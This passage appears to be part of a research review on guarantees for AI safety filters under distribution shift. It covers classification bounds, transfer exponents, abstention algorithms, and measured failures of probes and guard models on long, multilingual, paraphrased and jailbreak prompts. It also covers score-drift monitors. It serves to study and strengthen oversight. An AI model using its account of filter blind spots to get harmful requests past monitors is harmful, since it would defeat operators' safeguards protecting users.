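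Singh and Khim find the same pattern under uniform class imbalance. The largest error in estimating η, divided by r, is of order (nr)^(−β/(2β+d)), up to logarithmic factors, and they prove a nearly matching lower bound. The best k is much larger than for balanced classes. If harm is instead concentrated in a small region where η is close to 1, a k that large averages the region with its harmless surroundings, and the estimate there can fall towards zero. A developer therefore needs to know which kind of imbalance the traffic has. Plain requests for malware resemble the concentrated kind, while innocent-looking requests that a few senders misuse resemble the uniform kind.

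Some of their guarantees have explicit constants. If the score is fixed in advance, a million labelled examples are enough to estimate the share of traffic in each category (such as "harmful and passed") to within 1.3 percentage points with 95% confidence, for any threshold on the score. When only 0.1% of traffic is harmful, this doesn't limit the miss rate, because the margin of error is larger than the entire harmful share.

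Developers can avoid much of the scarcity by deliberately collecting harmful examples, as Alfano and colleagues did. This lets developers choose the number of harmful and harmless examples separately, which suits a theory that treats the two errors separately.

### Capping one error and minimising the other

Weighting the two kinds of error requires people to agree how many blocked students are as bad as one missed attack. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2015), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification under High-Dimensional Settings*, note that there may be no consensus and that assigning such weights may not be morally acceptable. In Neyman–Pearson classification, the user instead caps one error rate, and the method minimizes the other. Alfano and colleagues similarly set their probe's threshold by capping false alarms.

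Zhao and colleagues' experiment on a childhood cancer illustrates the difference. They repeatedly trained classifiers on gene data from 164 patients and tested them on another 82, of whom 15 were at high risk. Penalised logistic regression missed 52.9% of the high-risk patients on average. A Neyman–Pearson method with a 5% cap on that miss rate missed 3.8%, but it also flagged 76.1% of the low-risk patients. Overall error was about 18% for logistic regression and 63% for the Neyman–Pearson method, so choosing by overall error would favour logistic regression even though it missed more than half of the high-risk patients.

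If the distributions of harmful and harmless inputs are known, the Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the best rule. It blocks x when the ratio of x's frequency among harmful inputs to its frequency among harmless ones is high enough. This ratio equals (1 − p)η(x) / (p(1 − η(x))), so the rule is again a threshold on η, now set by the cap. Meeting the cap can require many false alarms. The best rule that keeps the coding assistant's miss rate at 10% blocks all the network scans and malware requests and a random 44% of the ordinary coding questions, which gives a false-alarm rate of 45%.

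In practice, a method has to learn both the ratio and the threshold from data. Zhao and colleagues require the learned classifier to stay within the cap with high probability, and its other error to approach the best possible at a known rate. They cite a proof that empirical risk minimisation applied directly to error counts can't guarantee both. Huang (2026) adds in *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* that any learned classifier that approaches the best rule as data accumulate may exceed the cap when trained on a finite sample. The standard method exceeds its cap on average, because a classifier tends to make fewer errors on the data used to select it than on new data. Huang's corrected procedures control the error on average or with high probability.

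The theory needs a margin condition here as well, now at a threshold that nobody knows beforehand. Zhao and colleagues add a detection condition, which requires at least a minimum share of the capped class to lie just beyond the threshold so that the method can locate it. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) describes both conditions as critical. They pull in opposite directions, since a hard margin leaves no inputs near the threshold and so violates the detection condition. (Zhao and colleagues' argument that some such condition is necessary is unconvincing. It considers a range of ratios that contains no inputs from the capped class, but a finite ratio then means that the range contains none from the other class either.)

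### Easy and hard families of filters

Kalan and Kpotufe (2024), in *Distribution-Free Rates in Neyman-Pearson Classification*, assume no margin or smoothness conditions. They fix a family of classifiers with VC dimension V, cap the false-alarm rate below 1/2, and ask how close a method can get to the lowest miss rate in the family. The best guaranteed convergence rate depends on whether the family separates three points. A family does so if it contains two classifiers that, for some three inputs, both pass the first, while only one blocks the second and only the other blocks the third.

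If a family separates three points, the best guaranteed excess miss rate is of order √(V/n), up to logarithms, where n counts only harmful examples. Two filters may both stay within the cap while each catches attacks the other misses, so the method has to compare two proportions, and the sampling noise in that comparison is of order 1/√n.

Without three-point separation, for any two filters that respect the cap, one blocks everything the other blocks. This is because each filter blocks less than half of the harmless inputs, so some input passes both. If each filter also blocked an input that the other passed, the family would separate three points. The method should therefore choose the filter that blocks the most. If such a filter exists and the harmless distribution is known, the excess miss rate is zero. If for every filter that respects the cap there is another that blocks slightly more,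 the rate is V/n.

In ordinary classification, by contrast, no family with more than one classifier has a distribution-free rate faster than 1/√n.

Every family with a VC dimension of at least 3 separates three points, so this includes linear probes with two or more activations. The earlier probe has V = 3,585. With a constant of 1 and 250,000 harmful examples, roughly the number in Alfano and colleagues' corpus, √(V/n) is 12 percentage points. Kalan and Kpotufe's theorem leaves its constants unspecified, but their proof of the upper bound contains explicit ones. With those, the bound at 95% confidence is 1.7, which doesn't limit the miss rate because a miss rate can't exceed 1. Reducing the bound to 5 percentage points would take about 470 million harmful examples.

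When the harmless distribution is also unknown, the method needs a separate harmless sample and some slack in the cap. For a slack of ε₀ and a failure probability of δ₀, a sample of order (V + log(1/δ₀))/ε₀² is enough, up to logarithmic factors. For the same probe, with a slack of one percentage point and 95% confidence, this is about 36 million harmless examples if the constant is 1.

This theory measures the errors an operator cares about and shows which kind of data is in short supply. But it bounds only the excess error over the best filter in the family. If the best linear probe under the cap misses 30% of attacks, a small excess doesn't make the learned probe safe. The results also assume that labels are correct and traffic doesn't change. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) controls the capped error under noisy labels, but only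 in the limit of large samples. *Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift* (2025) allows both harmful and harmless inputs to change after training.

Thresholds on a fixed score are the most useful easy family. Lowering the threshold only adds to what the filter blocks, so these filters are nested and V is 1, regardless of how many parameters the scoring network has. After training, a developer can therefore set the threshold on held-out data with far fewer examples than a guarantee for the training itself would need.

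## What happens to the bounds when deployment traffic differs from training data?

The theorems so far assume that a filter's future inputs come from the same distribution as its training data, which is rarely true in deployment. Researchers call the training distribution the source and the deployment distribution the target.

### Four kinds of change

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes while η(x), the probability of harm, stays the same for every input. For example, a coding assistant that becomes popular with security professionals gets more requests to scan networks, but labellers judge each request as before. This shift breaks a step in Audibert and Tsybakov's proof. Their estimate of η at x relies on about nh^d training examples within a distance h of x, and there may be far fewer if inputs like x are rare in the training data. The argument for empirical risk minimisers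 fails too, because the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data may make many on inputs that the data hardly covers.

Harm may also become more or less common. If this happens only because users send more malware requests and fewer coding questions, it is covariate shift again. In label shift, the proportions of harmful and harmless inputs change, but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. This multiplies the odds of harm, η/(1 − η), by the same factor for every input, as reweighting the training labels does. Suppose label shift lowers the prevalence of harm in the coding assistant's traffic from 10.08% to 1%. The factor is about 0.09, so η for network scans drops from 0.6 to 0.12, and the best verdict changes from block to pass. The old Bayes classifier errs on 2.1% of the new traffic, the new one on 0.55%, and a filter that blocks nothing on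 1%.

Label shift breaks the step that compares the estimate of η with 1/2, because the estimate approaches the source's η instead of the target's. Label shift is still the easiest of the four changes to handle. A finished filter's miss rate and false-alarm rate don't change, and a developer who knows both prevalences can correct the scores by the same factor. If every η is 0 or 1, the factor has no effect and label shift is a kind of covariate shift.

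If a company rewrites its policy or replaces its labelling model, the same text may get a different label. More training data with the old labels then brings the estimate closer to the old η but does not reduce the gap between the old η and the new one.

*Phase Transition in Nonparametric Minimax Rates for Covariate Shifts on Approximate Manifolds* (Wang, Deb and Mukherjee, 2025) lists covariate shift and label shift as separate settings, along with posterior drift and concept shift, two names for changes in how labels depend on inputs. None of these terms covers users who choose their inputs in response to the filter. The classical proof fixes an input x and bounds the probability that a random training set gives a bad estimate there. That bound doesn't apply to an attacker, who picks x after training and can look for one where the actual training set gave a bad estimate.

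### Measuring how well the source covers the target

Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, extend the classical theory to covariate shift. They compare how much of the source and how much of the target lies in small balls. Let B(x, r) be the ball of radius r around an input x, and let Δ be the largest distance between any two inputs. The transfer exponent γ is the smallest number for which some constant C between 0 and 1 satisfies

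P_source(B(x, r)) ≥ C (r/Δ)^γ P_target(B(x, r))

for almost every target input x and every radius r up to Δ. If γ = 0, every neighbourhood gets at least a fixed fraction of the source data it would get if the source were the target. If γ = 2, that fraction can fall to a quarter each time the radius halves.

| How source and target are related | γ | What it could mean for a filter |
|---|---|---|
| No input is more than a fixed number of times as common in the target as in the source | 0 | Security questions become ten times as common |
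| The source density falls to zero at some point as a power of the distance, and the target density doesn't | that power | Developers collected few examples close to one kind of request |
| The target lies on a surface with fewer dimensions than the source | the difference in dimensions | A broadly trained filter protects a specialised product |
| Some target inputs lie outside the region the source covers | infinite | Users write in a language missing from the training data |

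The exponent γ depends on the direction of transfer. A filter trained on broad traffic can be useful for a narrow product, but if the narrow product's traffic has fewer dimensions, γ is infinite for a filter trained on that traffic and deployed on the broad traffic.

Kpotufe and Martinet's classifier is the k-nearest-neighbour rule, applied to n_S labelled source examples and n_T labelled target examples together. They assume that η has smoothness β of at most 1, and that the target satisfies the margin condition and has a density floor in d dimensions. With a suitable k,

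excess risk on the target ≤ C (n_S^((2β+d)/(2β+d+γ)) + n_T)^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)).

The rate depends on how many source examples lie near a target input x. A ball of radius h around x contains about h^d of the target distribution and therefore, by the definition of γ, at least about h^(d+γ) of the source distribution. The estimate at x can use about n_S h^(d+γ) source labels, so its random error is about one over the square root of that number. Using examples up to a distance h from x adds an error of about h^β. Setting the two errors equal gives h = n_S^(−1/(2β+d+γ)). As in the classical proof, the margin condition then turns an error of h^β in the estimate of η into an excess risk of about h^(β(1+α)). With source labels alone, the rate is therefore n_S^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d+γ)), which is the classical rate with d replaced by d+γ.

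The next table shows the bound for α = β = 1, d = 10 and a million source labels, with all constants set to 1. The second column gives the number of target labels that would produce the same bound as the million source labels.

| γ | Equivalent number of target labels | Bound with source labels only | Bound after adding 10,000 target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 32,000 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
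| 12 | 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| 36 | 32 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| infinite | 1 | 1 | 0.22 |

An exponent of 12 could arise if the training data had 22 dimensions and the product's traffic had ten. Twenty-two is the lowest of Tsukagoshi and Sasano's estimates for text embeddings prepared for classification. In that case, 1,000 labels from the product's own traffic would lower the bound as much as the million source labels. Adding source data would also help much less, because halving the bound takes 4,096 times as much of it at γ = 12, compared with 64 times as much at γ = 0.

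Dropping the density floor makes little difference. Without it, the bound with source labels alone is 0.12 at γ = 0 and 0.33 at γ = 12.

### Why unlabelled traffic doesn't improve the rate

An operator may have few labels from deployment but billions of unlabelled prompts. Kpotufe and Martinet show that these prompts can't improve the guaranteed rate. Their lower bound matches their upper bound up to a constant, except in a few boundary cases, and it holds even if the learner is given both input distributions exactly.

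The construction reuses Audibert and Tsybakov's small cells. In some of these cells, η lies slightly to one side of 1/2. The target inputs in such a cell all lie near its centre. The source puts the same total mass in the cell, but nearly all of it lies in an outer ring where η is exactly 1/2. Labels from the ring are coin tosses, so they contain no information about the centre. Only a fraction of about r^γ of the source examples in a cell of width r are useful.

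All the problems in this family have the same two input distributions and differ only in their labels, so the inputs can't help a learner work out which problem it faces.

*On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, by Ben-David and Urner, describes settings where unlabelled target data provably helps. This is compatible with Kpotufe and Martinet's result because the assumptions differ. Ben-David and Urner assume that some classifier in a small known class labels the target perfectly. The total number of examples needed still grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, but most of the examples can be unlabelled. Kpotufe and Martinet assume only that η is smooth, so a label gives information about nearby inputs but not distant ones.

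Unlabelled traffic can still help a developer decide what to label. Kpotufe and Martinet adapt an earlier procedure that checks the 2k nearest neighbours of each traffic input, among source and traffic inputs together, and selects the input for labelling only if fewer than k of those neighbours are already labelled. Their version does this for many values of k at once. The resulting classifier has nearly the best possible rate, without the developer having to know γ, α, β or d. With high probability, the procedure selects no inputs for labelling when n_S^(d/(d+γ)) is at least a constant times the number of traffic inputs. With a million source labels, d = 10, γ = 12 and a constant of 1, this condition holds for up to about 530 traffic inputs.

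### Why γ is unknown

A certifier needs to know γ, but Kpotufe and Martinet acknowledge that it is unknown in practice. γ is defined over balls of every size around almost every target input, and a sample contains no information about balls too small to hold any examples. As with the margin exponent α, a change too small to show up in most samples can alter γ completely. For example, γ becomes infinite if even a tiny share of the traffic moves to a region that the source never covers.

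Rare gaps in coverage add little to the overall error, however. Kpotufe and Martinet prove that if the source covers all but a share ε of the traffic with exponent γ, the rest adds at most ε to the bound. A tester who established that at most 0.1% of traffic was badly covered could therefore account for it by adding 0.1 percentage points to the bound. But the tester would still need a value of γ for the remaining 99.9%, and the added 0.1 points don't limit the miss rate. If 0.1% of traffic is harmful, the badly covered inputs could include every harmful one, and new kinds of attack are especially likely to be missing from the training data.

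### Refinements for regression

Recent work has made the theory more precise for regression, where the goal is to estimate a function such as η with low average squared error. These results don't directly bound the misclassification rate.

A product's traffic is unlikely to lie exactly on a low-dimensional surface. Wang and colleagues let it lie within a distance ρ of a surface with d dimensions, inside a source with D dimensions, and find two regimes. When ρ is small, the rate is the same as if the traffic lay exactly on the surface. Once ρ is well above a threshold, the squared error falls as

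(n_S + n_T ρ^(−(D−d)))^(−2β/(2β+D)),

so each target label counts as ρ^(−(D−d)) source labels.

For D = 22, d = 10, β = 1, a million source labels and 10,000 target labels, the threshold is about 0.46, on a scale where each coordinate of the traffic runs from −1 to 1. With ρ close to zero and constants of 1, the error is 0.21. With ρ = 0.8, each target label is worth only about 15 source labels, and the error is 0.31. The transfer exponent does not reflect this difference. Traffic spread evenly through a layer around the surface has as many dimensions as the source, so γ = 0 however thin the layer is, and the thickness affects only the constant. Wang and colleagues note that applying transfer exponents directly can fail to give the best rate. They also cover β above 1.

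*A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* (Zamolodtchikov, 2026) covers inputs that can be arbitrarily large, for which transfer exponents become infinite. It replaces the exponents with a transfer function, the average of p(X)^(−u) over target inputs X, where p is the source density. This average is large when many target inputs lie where the source density is low, and it is usually infinite when u exceeds some critical value. With source labels alone, the squared error falls at about the slower of two rates, n_S^(−u) with u at that critical value and the usual n_S^(−2β/(2β+d)).

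Combining the two datasets can then give a better rate than either one alone. For example, suppose β = 1, d = 10, and there are a million source labels and 1,000 target labels. If the critical value is 1/12 for the source and 1/3 when the same average is computed with the target's own density, each dataset alone gives an error of 0.32, while both together give 0.22 (taking constants as 1 and ignoring logarithmic factors). This improvement relies on regularity assumptions that exclude the most irregular distributions allowed by the earlier theory. A developer would have to justify these assumptions and estimate the critical values, which depend on how the densities behave where data are scarcest.

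### When the meaning of harm changes

Kpotufe and Martinet also bound the effect of small changes in η. If η changes by at most ε on every input, their bound grows by

2C₀(2ε)^(1+α),

where C₀ and α come from the margin condition on the target. With C₀ = 0.5 and α = 1, a change of up to 0.05 adds 1 percentage point and a change of up to 0.1 adds 4. More source data can't reduce this term, since even a perfect estimate of the old η would be wrong about the new one. A larger α makes small changes less costly, because fewer inputs have η close enough to 1/2 for the verdict to flip.

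Policy changes are often much larger than this. If a company permits a kind of request it used to forbid, η may fall from nearly 1 to nearly 0, and the bound exceeds 1 even if such requests are rare.

Another standard bound depends on averages instead of the largest change, and covers changes in inputs and labels together. It belongs to a line of research that includes Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. In the form given by Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, any filter h satisfies

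target error of h ≤ source error of h + λ + discrepancy.

The joint error λ is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in a chosen family achieves. The discrepancy is the largest amount by which h's rate of disagreement with any one classifier in the family is higher on target inputs than on source inputs.

The proof takes three steps. Let f be the classifier with the smallest sum of errors.

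- On the target, whenever h is wrong, either f is wrong too or h and f disagree, so the error of h is at most the target error of f plus the rate at which h and f disagree there.
- That rate of disagreement exceeds the rate on the source by at most the discrepancy.
- On the source, h and f can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement is at most the sum of their source errors.

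Adding these up gives the source error of h, the discrepancy, and the two errors of f, which sum to λ.

Unlike the minimax rates, this bound has no unknown constants and applies to the filter the developer trained, however they trained it. A developer can estimate the source error from held-out data and the discrepancy from unlabelled inputs. But λ depends on target labels. Suppose the inputs stay the same, but a new labelling model disagrees with the old one on 15% of them. Every classifier contradicts at least one of the two models on each of those inputs, so λ is at least 15%. A developer with labels from only one of the models can't discover this. Stavropoulos, citing *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010), notes that λ generally can't be estimated without target labels and is unavoidable in the worst case. With a random sample of target labels,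 the developer could estimate λ, but measuring the filter's error on that sample would be simpler and more informative.

The bound is loose even when deployment traffic matches the training data. If the best classifier in the family errs on 3% of inputs and the developer finds it, then λ is 6% and the bound is 9%. Stavropoulos shows how to remove the source-error term by instead training a filter to disagree with each candidate classifier on the traffic at most about as often as that candidate errs on the training data. A filter that meets this condition has a target error of at most about λ, or 6% in this example. The developer can check the condition without target labels, but λ is still unknown.

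Discrepancy terms can also be too pessimistic about changes in inputs. Kpotufe and Martinet describe a source spread evenly over a cube and a target spread evenly over a flat slice through it. Linear classifiers separate the two so well that common measures of discrepancy are at least 1/2 however much data there is. Yet γ is only 1, and the excess risk of a nearest-neighbour classifier goes to zero as the source sample grows. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, gives a version of the bound that adds the average change in the labelling function and the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that source and target assign to any set of inputs. That distance is 1 for the slice, so the bound is useless there.

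### Users who respond to the filter

Once users adapt, an average over a fixed distribution no longer describes the risk. A filter that errs on one prompt in a million has a very low misclassification rate on ordinary traffic, but an attacker who finds that prompt can send it repeatedly. Attackers can also succeed without knowing where the filter fails. If each rewording of a harmful request has an independent 1% chance of passing, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 rewordings passes.

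A bound that holds on every input at once would still hold under such a search. The exponential rates for a fixed representation come close to this, but Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues' assumption about the best penalised fit covers only inputs from the source, and attackers can send others.

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, obtain guarantees for arbitrary inputs by letting the classifier abstain and by giving it the unlabelled traffic before it selects where to abstain. They argue that both are necessary, because a classifier that must always answer will sometimes have to label inputs unlike anything in its training data, with no sound basis for the label. If it can abstain but doesn't have the traffic, it can't detect that an input it misclassifies has become very common.

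The Rejectron algorithm first trains an ordinary classifier h on the labelled data. It then searches the same family for a classifier that agrees with h on the training inputs but disagrees with h on many of the traffic inputs. Rejectron abstains wherever the two disagree, because the training data don't determine the label there. It repeats the search on the remaining inputs until no candidate disagrees with h on more than a small share of the traffic.

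The guarantee assumes that some classifier f in the family labels every input correctly, before and after deployment. Then h makes no training errors, so f and h agree on every training input. If h were wrong on many of the remaining traffic inputs, f would disagree with h on those inputs, and the search would not have stopped. Rejectron also never abstains on a training input, so it rarely abstains on new inputs from the source.

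Suppose there are n labelled examples and n traffic inputs, and the family has VC dimension V. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of traffic inputs that the classifier gets wrong and the share of unaltered source inputs on which it abstains are each at most

√(2V log₂(2n)/n) + log₂(1/δ)/n.

This holds even if an attacker who knows h and the algorithm chooses every traffic input, and it has no unknown constants. For a linear probe on eight numbers, V is 9, and with a million examples of each kind the bound is 1.9% at 95% confidence. For the earlier probe with 3,584 activations, V is 3,585 and the bound is 39%. Reducing it to 5% would take about 78 million labelled examples and as many traffic inputs.

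When the family contains a perfect classifier and the data doesn't shift, the learned classifier's error falls roughly as V/n. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that under arbitrary shift, no method can guarantee a sum of errors and rejections smaller than a constant times √(V/n).

In experiments on handwritten letters, one test set contained many copies of letters that the classifier had misread, and another mixed capitals with lower-case letters, the only kind used in training. The simplest version of the unsupervised algorithm was highly accurate on the inputs it accepted, and most of the inputs it rejected were adversarial examples or capitals.

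Several conditions make the guarantee hard to apply to a safety filter. The algorithm requires an exact empirical risk minimiser, and labels must follow a fixed rule without noise. If the best classifier errs on 1% of inputs in both source and target, no method can guarantee that its error and rejection rates add up to less than a constant times 10%, the square root of 1%. A filter in a live conversation also can't wait for the rest of the day's traffic before it answers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running such a method daily on an image detector's inputs and flagging the rejected ones for inspection, but this would find attacks only after they had passed.

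The theorem limits abstentions only on unaltered inputs. If half the traffic comes from attackers, the filter may abstain on all of that half, and the operator must decide whether to block those inputs. Even the 1.9% bound is too loose when only 0.1% of prompts are harmful, because the filter could miss every harmful prompt and still meet it.

### Testing for shift before trusting the filter

A developer could instead test the traffic first and use the filter only if the test passes. Checking directly whether two distributions are close can take a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension, and all known algorithms for computing the discrepancy take exponential time even for halfspaces. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) avoids both problems by testing only the properties that affect the classifier's error.

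One algorithm receives labelled source data and unlabelled traffic, then either rejects the traffic or accepts it and outputs a classifier. If some classifier in the family labels both the source data and the traffic perfectly, then with high probability any classifier the algorithm outputs has an error of at most ε on the traffic, however the traffic is distributed. The algorithm must also accept, with high probability, if the traffic inputs have the same distribution as the source inputs.

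One version compares moments, which are averages of products of coordinates. If all moments involving up to k coordinates are nearly the same in the traffic as under the training distribution, the algorithm fits a polynomial of degree k to the labels and classifies by its sign. This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is itself a polynomial, so matching enough moments ensures that two polynomials that are close on average under the training distribution are also close on the traffic. The true classifier must lie between two polynomials that are close to each other on average, but it need not be a polynomial itself. For 3,584 activations, checking all moments up to degree four requires computing about 7 trillion averages.

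For halfspaces through the origin, Klivans and colleagues have a faster method. If the labels are noise-free, the training data determine the boundary to within a small angle, so the label is uncertain only for inputs near the boundary. The algorithm measures the share of traffic in that region and accepts if it is small.

These results require the training inputs to follow a convenient distribution, such as a Gaussian. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, show that efficient algorithms need some such assumption. They prove that, without assumptions on the inputs, rejecting a whole batch of traffic is computationally equivalent to abstaining on individual inputs. An algorithm that rejects a batch has detected a difference between the training data and the traffic, so running it repeatedly on smaller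 regions of the input space can locate the inputs that cause the difference. Under a standard conjecture about a long-open learning problem, abstaining on individual inputs was already known to be hard for halfspaces, so deciding whether to reject a whole batch is hard too.

The hardness disappears for halfspaces if, before it sees the traffic, the algorithm can request labels for inputs it chooses. A developer can write new prompts and have a model label them, but the algorithm would choose points in activation space, and there may be no text that produces those points.

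The only results of this kind for neural networks concern regression. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gives algorithms that either reject the traffic or learn a function as accurate as the best network in a class, up to the unavoidable λ. For networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, the running time is polynomial if the training inputs are bounded and their moments satisfy a further condition. For deeper networks, the bound on the running time grows rapidly with depth. The algorithms fit polynomials by kernel methods instead of training a network by gradient descent, so the guarantee covers only the function they output, not the filter a developer already has.

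These algorithms may also reject traffic that differs only slightly from the training data, because they are guaranteed to accept traffic only if the input distribution hasn't changed at all. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) includes algorithms that must also accept inputs whose distribution is moderately close to a given reference distribution, for the simpler case where training and test data come from the same distribution.

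Even a perfect test of the inputs can't detect a change in the labels. When labels are noisy or the policy has changed, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan guarantee an error of at most a constant times λ, plus ε, and prove that every algorithm's error must depend on λ. When the test accepts, the guarantee covers only the distribution that produced the tested traffic. If users change their prompts after the filter goes live, the operator has to collect new traffic and run the test again.

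## How much accuracy do safety filters lose when traffic changes, and can operators see it?

An operator can't determine the transfer exponent of real traffic, but researchers can measure how much accuracy a filter loses on data unlike its training set. The losses range from almost none to nearly all of it, depending on what changed and how varied the training data were.

### Unfamiliar datasets

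Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained linear probes to recognise malicious prompts, using 105,000 examples from 18 public datasets. In ordinary cross-validation, which tests on a random part of the pooled data, a probe on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one 99.6% of the time. When Fomin instead held out one whole dataset at a time for testing, the figure fell to 91.2%. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

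The probes had partly learned to recognise datasets instead of attacks. Most of the datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a probe that recognises the formatting of an email archive can label its prompts correctly without detecting an attack. Fomin trained a classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time. Standard remedies, such as reweighting the examples, did not close the gap.

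Narrower training data can lead to much larger losses. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained each probe on one harmless and one malicious dataset. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out examples from the same two datasets, but caught between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests in two other collections.

To find out why, the researchers had a language model rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones with the same grammar, for example by changing "bomb" to "bread" in "How to make a bomb". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these. When the language model also changed the phrasing, the probes classified at least 83% correctly, so they had been responding largely to the phrasing. Wu and Wei's matched pairs of training texts make phrasing a much less useful cue.

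### Length, language and kind of harm

How much accuracy a filter loses also depends on its design. Kramár and colleagues tested a linear probe that averages its score over all tokens. It missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of attacks hidden in very long prompts, where a few harmful tokens hardly affect the average. Another probe, which takes the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens, missed 8.58% of the short attacks and 3.03% of the long ones. Neither probe's training data contained long prompts. But the second probe missed 42.46% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, so robustness to one kind of shift doesn't imply robustness to another.

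The language of the prompts can affect accuracy just as much. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) reports F1 scores on toxic prompts in many languages for guard models, which are language models fine-tuned as safety filters.

| Guard model | English | Spanish | Korean | Arabic | Average over all languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NemoGuard-8B | 95.4 | 78.1 | 67.2 | 21.1 | 42.7 |
| WildGuard-7B | 93.9 | 80.3 | 52.9 | 17.3 | 43.9 |
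| PolyGuard-Qwen-7B | 91.2 | 89.0 | 86.9 | 84.9 | 80.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-4B (strict setting) | 92.1 | 88.9 | 86.3 | 88.4 | 85.0 |

The model with the highest English score has the lowest average. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, also found that every model family scored highest in English, and calls English-centred evaluation a "deceptive ceiling".

Performance also varies with the kind of harm and the format of the input. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested guard models against the published policies of real platforms, and the models caught an average of 47.9% of the harmful examples in social-media content. *UniGuard* (2026) tested filters on records of AI agents' actions. A small Qwen3Guard model scored 56.57 F1 points below the paper's own filter of the same size, so its F1 was at most about 43 out of 100.

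One task in the PAN 2026 competition combined several of these changes. Entrants had to judge whether an AI model's reasoning in response to a query was unsafe. The training examples were in one language and averaged 40 to 56 steps, while the test examples covered more than 15 languages and averaged five steps. Condrey (2026), in *Writerslogic at PAN 2026*, trained a multilingual model, XLM-RoBERTa, whose macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) fell from 0.834 in validation to 0.448 on the test set. Tossing a coin scores about 0.5 if the classes are balanced. Condrey's final entry instead combined prompts to general-purpose language models with rules for spotting refusals, and scored 0.66. The winning entry scored 0.75.

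Condrey describes validation and test scores as inversely related, but the reported figures don't support this. The two methods with the best validation scores, 0.834 and 0.793, scored 0.448 and 0.500 on the test set, while the two weakest methods scored 0.362 and 0.350. Validation scores still helped identify the better methods here, but they greatly overstated test performance.

### When the embedding model changes

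Many filters take embeddings from another model as input, so when developers update that model, the filter's inputs can change even if users' prompts don't. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated such updates in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. They trained a logistic regression to recognise toxic comments from embeddings scaled to length 1. Without changing the classifier, they added random noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the test embeddings and rescaled them to length 1.

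Before the drift, the classifier scored a toxic comment above a harmless one 85% to 90% of the time. This rate fell by less than 5% when the drift σ was below 0.01, but it was close to 50%, or chance, when σ was above 0.02. The paper describes this as a failure threshold at 1% to 2% drift.

The classifier's confidence was little help in detecting the failure. Average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the wrong verdicts had confidence above 0.8. This can happen because the noise may change the sign of the score without bringing it closer to zero. According to a chart caption in the paper, the calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) rose from 6.1% to 26.9% at the largest drift, where only 36% of high-confidence predictions were correct. The paper's text instead gives a rise from 1.2% to 22.6%, and an accuracy of 56% at 90% confidence.

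The simulated drift is also much larger than a reader would expect from "1% to 2%". The noise affects each of 896 coordinates, so at σ = 0.02 its length is about 0.02 × √896 = 0.6, or 60% of the embedding's length. This turns the embedding by about 31 degrees, whereas the paper states 1 degree. At the largest drift, σ = 0.15, the noise is about 4.5 times as long as the embedding.

Sahoo and colleagues report a similar collapse when they shift all the embeddings by the same vector. This is hard to explain because, before rescaling, such a shift changes every score of a linear classifier by the same amount and leaves the order of the scores intact.

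The experiment shows that a broken filter can remain confident, but it doesn't show that real updates break filters. Sahoo and colleagues say the size of drift in real updates is unknown, and updates may not resemble random noise. Their advice to retrain the filter whenever the underlying model changes is still sensible, because a new model's coordinates may not mean the same as the old one's.

### Watching the scores

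Operators rarely get labels while a filter is running, so many monitors track changes in its scores instead. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a monitor that compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference set. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest difference between the two groups in the share of scores below any threshold. For example, if 50% of the reference scores but only 20% of recent ones are below 0.1, the statistic is at least 0.3. The monitor raises an alarm when the statistic exceeds a level that simulated harmless streams rarely reach.

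Leong tried four classifiers and five kinds of shift:

- paraphrased harmful prompts
- prompts in Singlish, a variety of English spoken in Singapore
- harmful requests inside long texts
- publicly known jailbreaks
- attacks with a suffix optimised to fool a classifier

Repeating this with 20 random seeds and two window sizes gave 800 runs. Each stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from the shifted set. A run counted as a detection only if the alarm came after the shift and a parallel stream without a shift produced no alarm. The monitor met this standard in 694 runs, or 86.8%. It raised an alarm in all 800, so the other 106 runs failed because of false alarms. With the shorter window, the alarm came about 40 prompts after the shift on average.

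Leong points out that these results show how well the monitor detects a change in the score distribution, not a loss of accuracy. The streams switch from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, so even a filter that caught every harmful prompt would set off the alarm.

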